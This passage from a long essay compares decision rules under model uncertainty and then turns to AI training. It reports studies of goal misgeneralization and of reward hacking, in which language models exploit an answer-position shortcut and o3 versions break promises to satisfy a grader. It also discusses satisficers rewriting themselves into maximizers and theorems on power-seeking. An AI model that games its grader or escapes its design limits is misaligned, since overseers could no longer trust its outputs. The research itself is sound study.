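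Ben-Haim offers info-gap theory as a response to the optimizer's curse that needs no prior. The planner first decides on a result r that would be good enough. She then chooses the option that can withstand the largest error and still deliver it:

$$\hat h(f)=\max\left\{h:\min_{v\in\mathcal V(h)}v(f)\ge r\right\}$$

$\mathcal V(h)$ contains all the values the options could have if the estimates were wrong by up to h. Suppose h = 1 means both assumptions fail as badly as in the payoff table, and losses are proportional to h. A barrier's robustness is then its nominal value minus r, divided by its total loss when both assumptions fail.

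| Required value (r) | Tuned | Padded | Earth bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 70 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |

Which barrier is most robust depends on how much value the council requires. If it requires 100, it can only choose the tuned barrier, which leaves no room for error in the model. Maxmin takes a fixed limit on the model's error and maximizes the value guaranteed within it, whereas info-gap looks for the option that can tolerate the most error and still deliver the required value.

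A quantile rule is a compromise between looking only at the worst outcome and looking only at the best. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, studies someone who picks a number τ between 0 and 1 and, for τ above 0, scores each option by

$$Q_\tau(f)=\inf\{z:\Pr[u(f)\le z]\ge\tau\}$$

With τ = 0.5 this is the median. With τ = 0 the rule depends only on the worst outcome, and with τ = 1 only on the best. If the engineers' probabilities are right, the tuned barrier has a median of 100 and ranks first. With τ = 0.05 it scores 40, while the padded barrier scores 65 and the bank 55.

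A quantile rule depends only on how outcomes rank, so changing their utilities without changing their order does not change the choice. The river council misjudged how much worse a broken wall was than the other outcomes, but this would not have affected its choice under a quantile rule. For the same reason, the rule does not account for how bad rare disasters are. If the tuned barrier's worst outcome were −1,000,000 instead of 0, its median would still be 100, although its expected utility would fall to about −9,900. Rostek says the rule should not be used where the spread of outcomes matters.

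### How much depends on the settings

The choice depends heavily on the number that the council feeds into each rule.

| Rule | Tuned barrier if | Padded barrier if | Earth bank if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | highest admitted failure chance is below 23% | between 23% and 83% | above 83% |
| Penalty for model error | θ is above about 36 | between about 1.8 and 36 | below about 1.8 |
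| Budget of failures | Γ = 0 | Γ = 1 | Γ = 2 |
| Info-gap | required value is above 77 | between 56 and 77 | below 56 |
| Quantile | τ is above 19% | above 1% and up to 19% | 1% or less |

Hansen and colleagues acknowledge this problem for rules that use a set of models, and propose including models that the available data can't easily distinguish from the best guess. If an assumption failed in 2 of 20 comparable projects, a standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1% to 32%, and maxmin over that range picks the padded barrier. If it failed in 20 of 200, the interval is about 6% to 15%, and maxmin picks the tuned one. The council then becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates. But this works only if the future resembles the records, which a council worried about changing storms may not believe.

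Without some such limit, worst-case rules can be absurdly cautious. Rostek observes that people who looked only at the worst outcome would never invest or drive a car. Minimax regret can have a different flaw, which is that it ignores relevant data. Guggenberger and colleagues consider a doctor who judges treatments by a quantile of patients' outcomes, such as the median, on a scale from 0 to 1. She knows the median under the old treatment and has trial data on a new one. Suppose she treats every distribution of outcomes as possible. If the known median is above 0.5, the only rule that minimizes her maximum regret is never to use the new treatment, however good the trial results are. If it is below 0.5, she can minimize her maximum regret by always using the new treatment, even when the trial results are bad.

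Regret also depends on which other options are available. Suppose someone proposes floating houses, which are worth 100 if both assumptions fail and 0 otherwise. The padded barrier's largest regret rises from 15 to 50, because if both assumptions fail, it is worth 50 and the houses are worth 100. The bank's largest regret rises only from 40 to 45. The council switches from the padded barrier to the bank because of a plan it doesn't choose. This breaks the condition that Brown calls dominance, so no single ranking of the barriers can reproduce the rule's choices.

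### Looking only near one estimate

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap measures robustness outwards from a single estimate, even though its supporters recommend it for severe uncertainty, when that estimate may be far from the truth. Suppose the estimate's error could be anything from 0 to 10. Plan X is good enough only if the error is below 0.8, while Plan Y fails only if the error is between 0.7 and 0.9. Info-gap recommends X because it gives X a robustness of 0.8 and Y 0.7, even though Y is good enough over 98% of the range and X over only 8%.

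A defender can say that small errors are more likely than large ones. But that is a claim about probabilities, which the method was supposed to avoid. Ben-Haim's notes describe a "proxy property" that explains when such a claim is justified. Suppose that each plan's true value equals its estimate plus a scale s times an error ε, and that ε has the same distribution for every plan. If robustness is the estimate minus r, divided by s, the chance of achieving at least r is

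$$\Pr[\text{value}\ge r]=\Pr[\varepsilon\ge-\hat h]$$

The probability of an adequate result never falls as robustness rises, so the most robust plan also has the best chance of an adequate result, whatever the distribution of ε. This result requires the planner to assume that the errors differ only in scale and that she knows the scales. That assumption is false in cases like Sniedovich's, where a plan fails in one range and recovers beyond it. The objection is therefore decisive against treating info-gap robustness as robustness to everything, but it is less serious where the planner has good reason to think her estimate is roughly right.

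### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian may object that none of these rules is necessary. If the engineers are unsure about their model, they should assign probabilities to the alternatives and maximize expected utility over all of them. The forester who believed that 99% of sparks would land in the west might allow a 10% chance that they will land evenly. Her best layout then has 16 patches in the west and 4 in the east. If her original belief was right, this layout loses 3.2%, barely more than the tuned layout. If the sparks land evenly, it loses 7.8%, while the tuned layout loses 13.9%. She gets a sturdier forest by still maximizing expected utility, but with probabilities that better describe her beliefs.

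The same reasoning applies to Doyle's controller. The loss from running an unstable system grows without limit, so a designer who saw even a small chance that the actuator was 6% stronger than expected would reject the controller that fails at 5.6%.

To a Bayesian choosing between the barriers, doubt about the chance of failure is a reason for caution only if it changes the average chance. If the engineers think 5% and 15% are equally likely, the average is 10% and they should still build the tuned barrier. If they think 10% and 50% are equally likely, the average is 30% and they should build the padded one.

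On this view, a maxmin council acts as though it believed the worst forecast in its range. If the range is 5% to 30%, it makes the same choice as a Bayesian who is certain the chance is 30%. If the true chance is 10%, this caution lowers its expected utility by 8.5. Hansen and colleagues show that a robust control decision can similarly be interpreted as optimal under one fixed model that differs from the best guess.

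Ben-Haim's question about where the prior comes from applies even more strongly here, because the planner now needs a prior over whole models. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues add that a standard prior covers only models somebody has written down, all of which are simplifications. They compare the correct model to the phoenix, which everyone says exists but nobody can find. A Bayesian can reserve some probability for "something else", but must then say how well each barrier would do in that case.

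Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also describe how a planner can rank some options without a prior. She first ranks one option above another only if it is better under every model she considers, allowing for errors in each. If we leave out the allowance for errors and keep the range of 5% to 30%, the padded barrier is better than the bank under every forecast, so the council can reject the bank. The tuned barrier is better than the padded one under some forecasts and worse under others, so those two remain unranked. The evidence alone doesn't determine whether to rank them by assuming the worst, as maxmin does, or by averaging over the forecasts, as a Bayesian does.

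The Bayesian reply is right about an agent with a complete prior and unlimited computation. It is less helpful to real designers, who may have to choose before they can say how likely each kind of model error is. They can use a robust rule as an easy substitute for the missing part of the prior.

### Optimizing a different score

All of these rules still optimize. Each scores every option and picks the one with the best score, whether that score is a guaranteed value, a largest regret, a quantile or a tolerance for error. A computer can search a million designs for the highest guaranteed value as thoroughly as for the highest expected value. The rules also don't correct a misspecified objective unless someone includes uncertainty about the objective itself. For example, if the council's utilities leave out the people who live on the site, a robust barrier will displace them just as a tuned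 one would.

These rules can help a great deal when the objective is correct but the model is wrong. If each assumption really has a 40% chance of failing, rather than the 10% the engineers estimated, the padded barrier has an expected utility of 71 and the tuned one 60, so a council gains 11 by choosing the padded barrier. If the engineers are right, it loses 8.5. The better choice therefore depends on how likely the council thinks each case is. If these are the only two cases, the padded barrier is better when the 40% case has a probability above about 44%. Anyone who chooses a robust rule for its results therefore has to make a rough judgment of probabilities, which the rule was meant to avoid.

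The protection also covers only the errors somebody has allowed for. In Hansen and Sargent's rule, the penalty is infinite for any model that gives a positive probability to something the best guess rules out. In the continuous-time version that Hansen and colleagues study, the opponent can change the average direction in which a system moves but not the size of its random fluctuations. If a drifting ship could smash the padded barrier but the engineers' model gives that no chance, no value of θ will make the council take it into account. Like Carlson and Doyle's forest, the barrier is then robust to the shocks its designers considered and possibly brittle to the rest.

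## When aiming directly at the right objective fails to achieve it

Even with the right score and an accurate model, an agent may not get the best result if it tries to raise that score at every step. This happens to programs that search for solutions, to people, and to AI systems that learn their goals from training.

### Searches that end in a dead end

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, had a simulated robot drive through a maze to an exit within a fixed time. A small neural network steered the robot, using sensors that showed the distance to nearby walls and the direction of the exit. Lehman and Stanley evolved this network instead of programming it. Each run kept a population of 250 networks, scored them, and bred new ones from the high scorers with small random changes. They compared three ways of scoring:

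- Distance: a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the exit in a straight line.
- Novelty: a robot scored higher the farther it finished from the nearest places where other robots, past and present, had finished.
- Random: each robot got a random score.

A run succeeded if some robot finished within five units of the exit.

| Score | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze without two outer walls |
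|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

The hard maze has dead ends that lead close to the exit. A robot that drives into one scores well on distance, while a robot that starts along the right route first moves away from the exit and scores badly. Selection therefore removes the networks that have begun to learn the way out. Suppose escaping a dead end takes three changes to a network, each with a 1% chance of appearing, and the first two only take the robot farther from the exit. If selection discards these partial solutions, all three changes have to appear at once, which takes about a million tries on average. A search that keeps partial solutions needs about 300 tries.

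Novelty search keeps them because, once many robots have finished in a dead end, a robot must finish somewhere else to score well.

Straight-line distance is arguably only a proxy, because a robot halfway along the right route is a better starting point than one stuck behind a wall near the exit. But an objective that counted only success would not have helped. Every failed robot would score zero, so selection would be random until the first success, and random selection succeeded in only 4 of 40 runs. Scoring robots by their distance from the exit along the corridors would avoid the trap, but the designers would already have to know the way out.

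Novelty search still used the objective in part, because the program had to check each robot against the exit to know when to stop. Lehman and Stanley also chose to measure novelty by where each robot finished. When they instead counted a finish as new only if its distance from the exit was new, the search solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Novelty search also depends on having a limited number of things to try. With two outer walls gone, robots could finish in endless new places outside the maze without learning anything about getting through it.

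Direct search is better once a solution is nearly right, because novelty search doesn't tend to refine what it finds. Lehman and Stanley suggest finding a rough solution with novelty search and then tuning it with the objective. They also doubt that novelty search suits tasks such as pattern classification, where no constraints like walls or physics limit what a program can do. Direct search also works when there are few dead ends, although in the medium maze it took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search.

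In all these mazes, the exit had the highest possible distance score, so the objective correctly identified the best outcome, but the search failed to find it. Novelty search succeeded while selecting just as strictly, since it maximized novelty with the same algorithm and settings. The experiment is therefore a reason to guide a search by something other than the final objective, not to search with less pressure.

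### People who do better by calculating less

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if people achieve its aims less well when they try to achieve them. Parfit imagines a mother, Clare, who could give her child a benefit or give a stranger a much larger one. She helps her child because she loves him. A consequentialist has to call this act wrong. But if Clare had been the kind of person who would help the stranger, she would have loved her child less, and the outcome might have been worse overall. Parfit calls her act "blameless wrongdoing". He does not think such cases refute consequentialism, because a consequentialist can say that people should have whichever motives lead to the best outcomes.

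Peter Railton defended a similar view the same year in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. In his example, Juan makes an extra trip to see his wife because she is unhappy, although the fare could help pay for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to a life that has good consequences but doesn't always decide by comparing consequences. Juan can act from love, as long as he would change how he lives if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible.

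A defender of maximizing can reply that these cases show only that constant calculation is a bad policy:

1. A correct objective takes account of the effects of people's motives and habits as well as their acts.
2. If constant calculation has worse effects, some policy of calculating less scores higher.
3. So someone who chooses among policies by the correct objective will choose to calculate less.

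Suppose the people in a village lend a boat only to those they trust to return it on time. Each loan is worth 10. One time in ten, keeping the boat for an extra day would add 5, after counting the owner's inconvenience. The villagers know each other well enough to tell who would keep it.

| Borrower's policy | Average value per request |
|---|---|
| Decide each time by consequences | 0, because nobody lends her the boat |
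| Always return the boat on time | 10 |
| Seem trustworthy, but keep the boat when that is better | 10.5, but the villagers would see through it |

The reply is right that always returning the boat is the best policy available, and that the objective itself identifies it. But an agent that takes the highest-scoring act at every moment can't follow that policy. On the tenth loan, the borrower has the boat and can gain 5 by keeping it. If she maximizes again at that point, she will keep it, so the villagers would not have trusted her. To get the 10, she has to be able to bind herself to a policy, like the council that wanted to commit to building the wall before the government's announcement.

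The reply also works only if someone notices when the policy stops being the best one. Under Railton's condition, Juan can notice this because he keeps the objective in the background. But that may not always be possible, since some friendships may survive only if neither friend would ever ask whether the friendship does enough good. Parfit accepts that a theory might even be "self-effacing", meaning its aims are best achieved if nobody believes it. In that case step 3 fails, because the best result comes from people who don't choose by the objective at all. The objective would still rank the results correctly, but having people maximize it would be a mistake. This goes further than a warning against constant calculation, though neither philosopher gives much reason to think ordinary life is like this.

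### Training that produces a different goal

Two things in AI training might be called optimizers. The training process adjusts a system until it scores well on an objective, and the resulting system may pursue a goal of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accordingly lists goal misgeneralization separately from mistakes in the goal that developers specify.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard example, in which an agent playing the game CoinRun learned to run to the end of a level instead of collecting a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent usually ran past it. Training the agent with the coin placed at random in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem.

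Counting the coins an agent collects can hide the failure, because the agent may pick one up by accident. After similar training, the agent in *CoinRun* (2023) got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain part of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They study levels, called revealing levels here, in which pursuing a wrong goal leads to different behaviour from pursuing the right one. They prove that if the share of revealing levels in training is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, a system can pass training while pursuing the wrong goal. For example, suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. If 1% of training levels are revealing, a system that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses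 at most 0.01 on average, so it may pass. If 90% of levels are revealing after deployment, and pursuing the wrong goal can lose more than 0.5 in each, the system can lose more than 0.45 on average.

This failure comes from too little optimization. If some training levels reveal the difference between the two goals, a system that did as well as possible on all of the training levels would have to behave correctly on those too. If none do, no amount of optimization on the training levels can distinguish between the two goals.

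Their remedy is minimax regret, which the town could also use to choose a flood barrier. Regret is how far the system falls short of the best possible return in a level. An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and the system trains on those. Because the system can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret in every level. If the system's highest regret is within 0.01 of that ideal, it falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible return in any level, however rare that level was in training.

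In practice the adversary has to find the revealing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three kinds of maze. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until revealing levels made up about 10% of training in two of them and about 1% in the third. The best adversary prevented this in all three, even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing, but it needed an exact calculation of the best possible return. When it had to estimate that return, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex maze. The method also needs a correct reward in unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have made mistakes.

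### The same failure in language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a version of the coin experiment for language models. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded models for choosing the correct answer, which was always option A. Every reward was accurate. They then tested the models on new questions with the answers in random positions.

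Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, chose answer A 99% of the time and got 26% of the questions right. After training on the same questions with shuffled answers, it got about 67% right. Other models, including the larger Qwen2.5 models, resisted the tendency to choose A, but size alone did not determine which ones did.

Some of the models could still do the maths. Another language model judged that in 66% of test cases, Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong answer even though its reasoning supported the correct one. A simpler check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, put this at 19%. The habit of choosing A also spread to questions on other subjects, such as biology and logic. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of those questions after 200 further steps of training with shuffled answers.

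Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also found that early training has lasting effects. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. They then offered the agents 276 pairs of objects, many of them new. The agents chose consistently enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two an agent would favour about 90% of the time. Agents trained on a second object were still somewhat drawn to features of the first, even those the second lacked. So an agent's final goal can depend on its whole training history, not just its latest objective. But the mazes were simple, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once.

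More training can also widen the gap. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model did what its developers intended or whatever it believed its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, would reward. These behaviours look the same when the grader rewards what the developers intended, so the researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents, some implying that the grader rewarded honesty and others that it rewarded finishing the task. They then put the copies in a situation where finishing a task meant breaking a promise.

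| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Broke it if the grader rewarded finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 24% | 40% |
| Later in training | 9% | 87% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and tended to grow on coding tests too. This is weaker evidence about correct objectives than the coin or the maths questions, because real graders make mistakes, and some of those mistakes may have affected the rewards in this run. But a correct grader would not have prevented the problem. A model that aims for the grader's approval would score as well as one that aims for the intended result, so training would not favor the second.

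### A general limit on optimization?

Maier, Maier and David draw a broad conclusion from failures like these. They argue that developers should put a principled limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI, whatever the quality of the objective. Their argument starts from the approximation, estimation and optimization errors described earlier, which add up to a trained model's shortfall:

$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)=\underbrace{L(\hat f)-L(\tilde f)}_{\text{optimization}}+\underbrace{L(\tilde f)-L(f_\Theta)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{L(f_\Theta)-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}$$

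L is a model's average loss in the real world, so lower is better. The best possible model is f\*, the best one the architecture can express is $f_\Theta$, the one that fits the training data best is $\tilde f$, and the one training actually produces is $\hat f$. Maier and colleagues say that none of the three errors can be negative, so if any one of them is positive, the trained model falls short of its objective.

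However, the optimization error can be negative. Suppose the four losses are 2 for f\*, 3 for $f_\Theta$, 7 for $\tilde f$ and 5 for $\hat f$. The approximation error is then 1, the estimation error 4 and the optimization error −2. Training stopped before it reached $\tilde f$, the closest fit to the data, and produced a model with a lower loss. Engineers often stop training early for this reason. This supports the case for a limit, since more optimization can make a model worse even if the developers wrote down the right objective. But the harm arises because training uses a finite sample in place of the real world, and a larger or more varied sample would reduce it.

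The next step relies on two mathematical papers about what happens to a goal when someone selects ever more strongly on a measure of it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result depends on how often the measure has extreme errors. If they are common enough, strong selection is useless or harmful. Maier and colleagues apply this mainly to the gap between the developers' intentions and the training objective. They add in a single sentence that the same reasoning covers the gap between a correct objective and its estimate from a sample.

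Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) report more mixed results in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the goal and the error are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, stronger selection keeps improving the goal. If the goal has a variance of 4 and an independent error has a variance of 1, raising the minimum score from 10 to 100 raises the expected goal from about 8 to about 80. The correlation between score and goal among the selected options falls from about 0.4 to about 0.04, but this does no harm.

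They also construct a case with frequent extreme errors in which selection drives the goal close to zero. In one version, the goal averages 1 without selection and about 0.0001 among options that score above 100. Making extreme errors rarer lowers the second average further, to about 0.000001, because they assume that the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. So the harm depends on where the errors occur as well as how large they are, and Maier and colleagues are too quick to treat the frequency of extreme errors as the main factor.

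Maier and colleagues concede that nobody can measure these errors for a general-purpose AI. They consider the harmful case a plausible default because an objective can leave out so many aspects of human preferences. That worry is reasonable for misspecified objectives but less convincing for a correct objective with a limited sample, since developers can collect more data where the model does badly, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues' adversary does. A general limit on optimization might restrict this kind of training too.

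The limit is also hard to choose. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance where optimization becomes harmful, and they propose stopping early to leave a safety margin. But without some idea of where that point is, nobody can tell whether a margin is large enough. They also propose restricting what a model can represent, but this could backfire, because the larger Qwen2.5 models were the ones that resisted the shortcut in Mishra and colleagues' experiment. The best defence of a limit is that losing control of an AI system would be irreversible, while stopping too early sacrifices only some performance. This supports caution even without a known threshold, but it doesn't determine how much caution is needed.

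### When better optimization would help

We can tell whether a failure counts against optimization or only against one method by asking whether a more thorough optimizer of the same objective would have avoided it. In the maze, a search that compared every network would find one that reaches the exit, because the exit has the highest score. The original search failed because it kept only small changes that helped immediately. The borrower would also do better by optimizing over whole policies, provided that she could keep to the one she chose, though calculating each act more carefully would not help her.

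In the coin example, whether more training would help depends on the training levels. If a few of them distinguish getting the coin from the wrong goal, more thorough training on those levels would correct the agent's goal. If none do, the agent could reach a perfect score and still have the wrong goal, and only adding levels that do would help. This counts against relying on a fixed set of examples, however well the system does on them.

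The case against optimization itself is strongest where optimizing harder makes the result worse and the developers have no better method. If they can't get more data, for instance, they should stop before the model fits the sample as closely as possible, even though their objective is correct. Stopping early may also be sensible in the o3 run, if further training would mainly teach the model to produce what its grader rewards. An ideal optimizer would avoid both problems, but developers have to decide how far to push the methods they have.

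## Satisficing: accepting what is good enough

One way to limit optimization is to decide beforehand what result would be good enough, and to stop on reaching it. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing" in the 1950s. People have since used the word for three different things:

- A stopping rule: someone looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets a set standard.
- A capped objective: utility rises up to some level, such as nine paperclips, and is flat above it.
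- An expected-utility threshold: any option whose expected utility reaches a set level is acceptable, even if the agent knows of a better one.

Only the expected-utility threshold clearly breaks with maximizing. A stopping rule can be the best way to maximize when searching is costly, and an agent with a capped objective simply maximizes that objective. (Info-gap theory also sets a required value, but it then maximizes robustness.)

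### When stopping early is the best policy

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, illustrate Simon's idea with a person who stops searching for an apartment once one is good enough. To add some numbers, suppose that apartments are worth anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and that each viewing costs 2 on the same scale. If the best apartment so far is worth r, one more viewing brings an expected gain of

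$$\int_r^{100}\frac{x-r}{100}\,dx=\frac{(100-r)^2}{200}$$

This is more than 2 as long as r is below 80, so the best policy is to take the first apartment worth at least 80.

| Standard | Average value of the apartment | Average number of viewings | Average value minus viewing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 2.5 | 75 |
| 80 | 90 | 5 | 80 |
| 95 | 97.5 | 20 | 57.5 |

Viewing a fixed number of apartments and choosing the best gives an expected result of at most 73.7. So a tenant who accepts the first apartment worth at least 80 maximizes her expected result, even though she probably never sees the best apartment in town.

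To calculate the standard of 80, she has to know how the values of apartments vary, which a newcomer wouldn't. Simon was interested in people who lack this kind of knowledge. Shinriki and colleagues study a learning rule for such cases. It subtracts a target from each option's average reward, then multiplies the result by the option's share of past trials. Suppose two options both have an average reward of 0.6, but the agent has used one in 80% of trials and the other in 20%. With a target of 0.5, they score 0.08 and 0.02, so the agent stays with the familiar option. With a target of 0.9, they score −0.24 and −0.06, so it tries the unfamiliar one.

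If the target lies halfway between the average rewards of the best and second-best options, only the best option meets it, so satisficing is equivalent to optimizing. If the target is too high for any option to meet, the agent never stops searching. In Shinriki and colleagues' simulations, the agent lost less when it adjusted an unattainable target in light of the evidence.

### Choosing less than the best on purpose

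The tenant stops because further viewings aren't worth the trouble. In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote argued, more radically, that a person may rationally choose less than the best even when she could have the better option with no extra effort or expense. In Slote's example, someone has had a good lunch and is neither hungry nor full. She would enjoy a snack from the refrigerator beside her desk, but she doesn't take one because she is fine as she is. Slote thinks morality is similar, so an act can be right if its consequences are good enough.

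Philip Pettit replied the same year that this is irrational. He accepts that it can make sense to set a standard in advance when searching takes a lot of time or effort. But he argues that once someone can see both options and judges one better, "it's good enough" is no reason to take the worse one, because the better one is also good enough and has something more in its favour.

If the person at her desk declines the snack because she values moderation, then going without it is the best option for her, and she is maximizing. To disagree with Pettit, Slote has to say that she may decline the snack even though having it would be better all things considered. Slote accepts this, and holds that a person can do more than rationality requires, just as she can do more than duty requires.

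The moral version of the view has worse implications than a skipped snack. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), Ben Bradley argues that satisficing theories permit people to prevent good gratuitously. Suppose that any outcome worth at least 80 is good enough. A nurse's patients will all recover without help, an outcome worth 100. If she makes one of them ill for another week, the outcome is worth 85, which is still good enough, so the theory permits it. A standard of 80% of the best available outcome, as in Brown's example, permits it too.

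One repair is to allow less than the best only when doing better would require a sacrifice from the agent. The nurse then may not harm her patient if she gains nothing by it, but she might be allowed to do it for a small bribe. In *Willpower Satisficing* (2019), Richard Yetter Chappell proposes setting the threshold by effort instead of outcomes, so that people must do at least as much good as they could with a certain amount of effort. The nurse must then not harm her patient, since refraining is better and takes almost no effort.

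This answers Bradley's objection but comes close to maximizing within a limit on effort. The limit is there because morality shouldn't demand too much of people, which doesn't apply to a flood plan or a computer program. If trying harder uses up money or electricity that people need, a correct objective already includes that loss.

### A capped objective doesn't limit effort

LessWrong's *Mild optimization* uses the example of an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But the AI can't be certain that the first car is pink, and a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success scores higher than one with 0.999. If it can always gain a little more certainty by using a little more energy, it will use all the energy it can get, just as Arbital's AI flooded the workshop to make sure of filling a cauldron.

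As with the cauldron, the excess comes from what the objective leaves out. A large enough penalty for each extra car would make the AI stop after one.

An expected-utility threshold removes the pressure to keep optimizing once a plan meets it. If the AI may carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, painting one car is acceptable, but so is painting every car on Earth. The threshold permits mild behaviour without requiring it, so what the AI does depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans.

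The two kinds of threshold also lead to different choices about long shots. A commenter on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considers a gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips. It produces 10 paperclips on average, so an agent that wants an expected total of at least 9 would accept it. If the agent's utility is capped at 9 paperclips, the gamble has almost no expected utility. A threshold on expected utility therefore does not protect against fanaticism if utility has no upper limit.

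### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

An AI that can change its own program might not remain a satisficer. Armstrong argues roughly as follows:

1. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches its threshold.
2. A maximizer's decisions produce at least as much expected utility as a satisficer's, unless other agents penalize it for being a maximizer.
3. So if a satisficer could reach its threshold by carrying out a plan itself, it could also reach it by turning into a maximizer and leaving the plan to that maximizer.
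4. If the plan is complicated and rewriting its own program is simple, becoming a maximizer is the easier way to reach the threshold.

This shows only that a satisficer might become a maximizer, since remaining a satisficer may also be acceptable. Another commenter found a case where it must become one. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips from a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10.

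| Sally's way of choosing | Prize if she loses the toss | Prize if she wins | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Maximizer | 8 | 10 | 9 |

As a satisficer, she would take the 9 paperclips because they meet her target. Before the toss, however, planning to take them gives her an expected prize of only 8.5, and planning to pick at random between 9 and 10 gives her only 8.75. She can raise her expected prize to 9 only by making sure she will refuse the first offer, so she turns herself into a maximizer.

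Sally has this problem because she judges each move separately, like the borrower who couldn't commit to returning the boat. If she could choose a whole strategy before the toss and keep to it, she would plan to refuse the 9 paperclips and wouldn't need to change how she chooses. She would act as a maximizer would in this game, but if several strategies reached her target in another game, she could still choose any of them.

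The example also depends on what the threshold applies to. If Sally's utility is capped at 9 paperclips, a prize of 10 is worth no more to her than a prize of 9. Her expected utility is then 8.5 either way, so she has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function. So neither definition guarantees that a satisficer will hold back.

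LessWrong describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer can approve of its own way of choosing, but it can equally approve of others, including maximizing. Without rewriting itself, it might build a separate machine that maximizes, or add a reasoning step that picks the highest-ranked plan, if that is as easy as picking a random plan from near the top.

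How much it matters that a satisficer can become a maximizer depends on why its designers chose satisficing. If the objective and the agent's beliefs are correct, the change can only improve the expected result. But if the designers set the threshold to guard against errors in the objective, the agent may abandon that safeguard without violating its design.

### Satisficers and power

Satisficing might also fail to prevent an AI from seeking power. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) consider a satisficer that picks at random among all the outcomes that reach its threshold. They illustrate their result with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man that has three final outcomes: a ghost eats Pac-Man, or he survives and gets either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the three outcomes have utilities of 10,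 5 and 0, in one of six possible orders.

| Utility of being eaten | Number of orders | Chance that a satisficer survives | Chance that a maximizer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

Both agents survive two-thirds of the time, averaged over the six orders. An agent that ignored utility and chose an outcome at random would survive equally often. Survival is common because two of the three outcomes require it, not because the agent optimizes hard. Changing the threshold does not change the average, as long as at least one outcome still reaches it.

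Turner and Tadepalli generalize this to cases where the outcomes that require power include n copies of the outcomes that don't. They take any utility function and consider every way of reassigning its values to different outcomes. For every version in which the agent is more likely to choose the outcomes that don't require power, there are at least n in which it is more likely to choose the outcomes that do. This holds for any decision rule that depends only on expected utilities, even one that always picks the worst option.

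The result relies on the agent being able to bring about whichever outcome it selects. The paper compares this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A satisficer that chose among ordinary actions instead of final outcomes might rarely reach a position of power, which is part of the reasoning behind quantilizers.

The theorem also counts every reassignment of utilities equally, although developers don't choose objectives at random. Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems don't establish the claims that the argument for existential risk from AI depends on. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build AI that seeks power against human interests, and aren't concerning if the AI shares those interests. So the theorem gives little reason to worry about a correct objective, but it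 does show that replacing "maximize" with "reach a threshold" is a weak safeguard when the objective might be wrong.

### Aiming for a target instead of a minimum

A threshold leaves room for maximizing because it has no upper limit. If an agent has to produce an expected total of exactly 6, it can't meet its goal by becoming a maximizer that produces 10. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, design agents with goals of this kind, which they call aspirations. With a single quantity and a single target, their algorithm works as follows:

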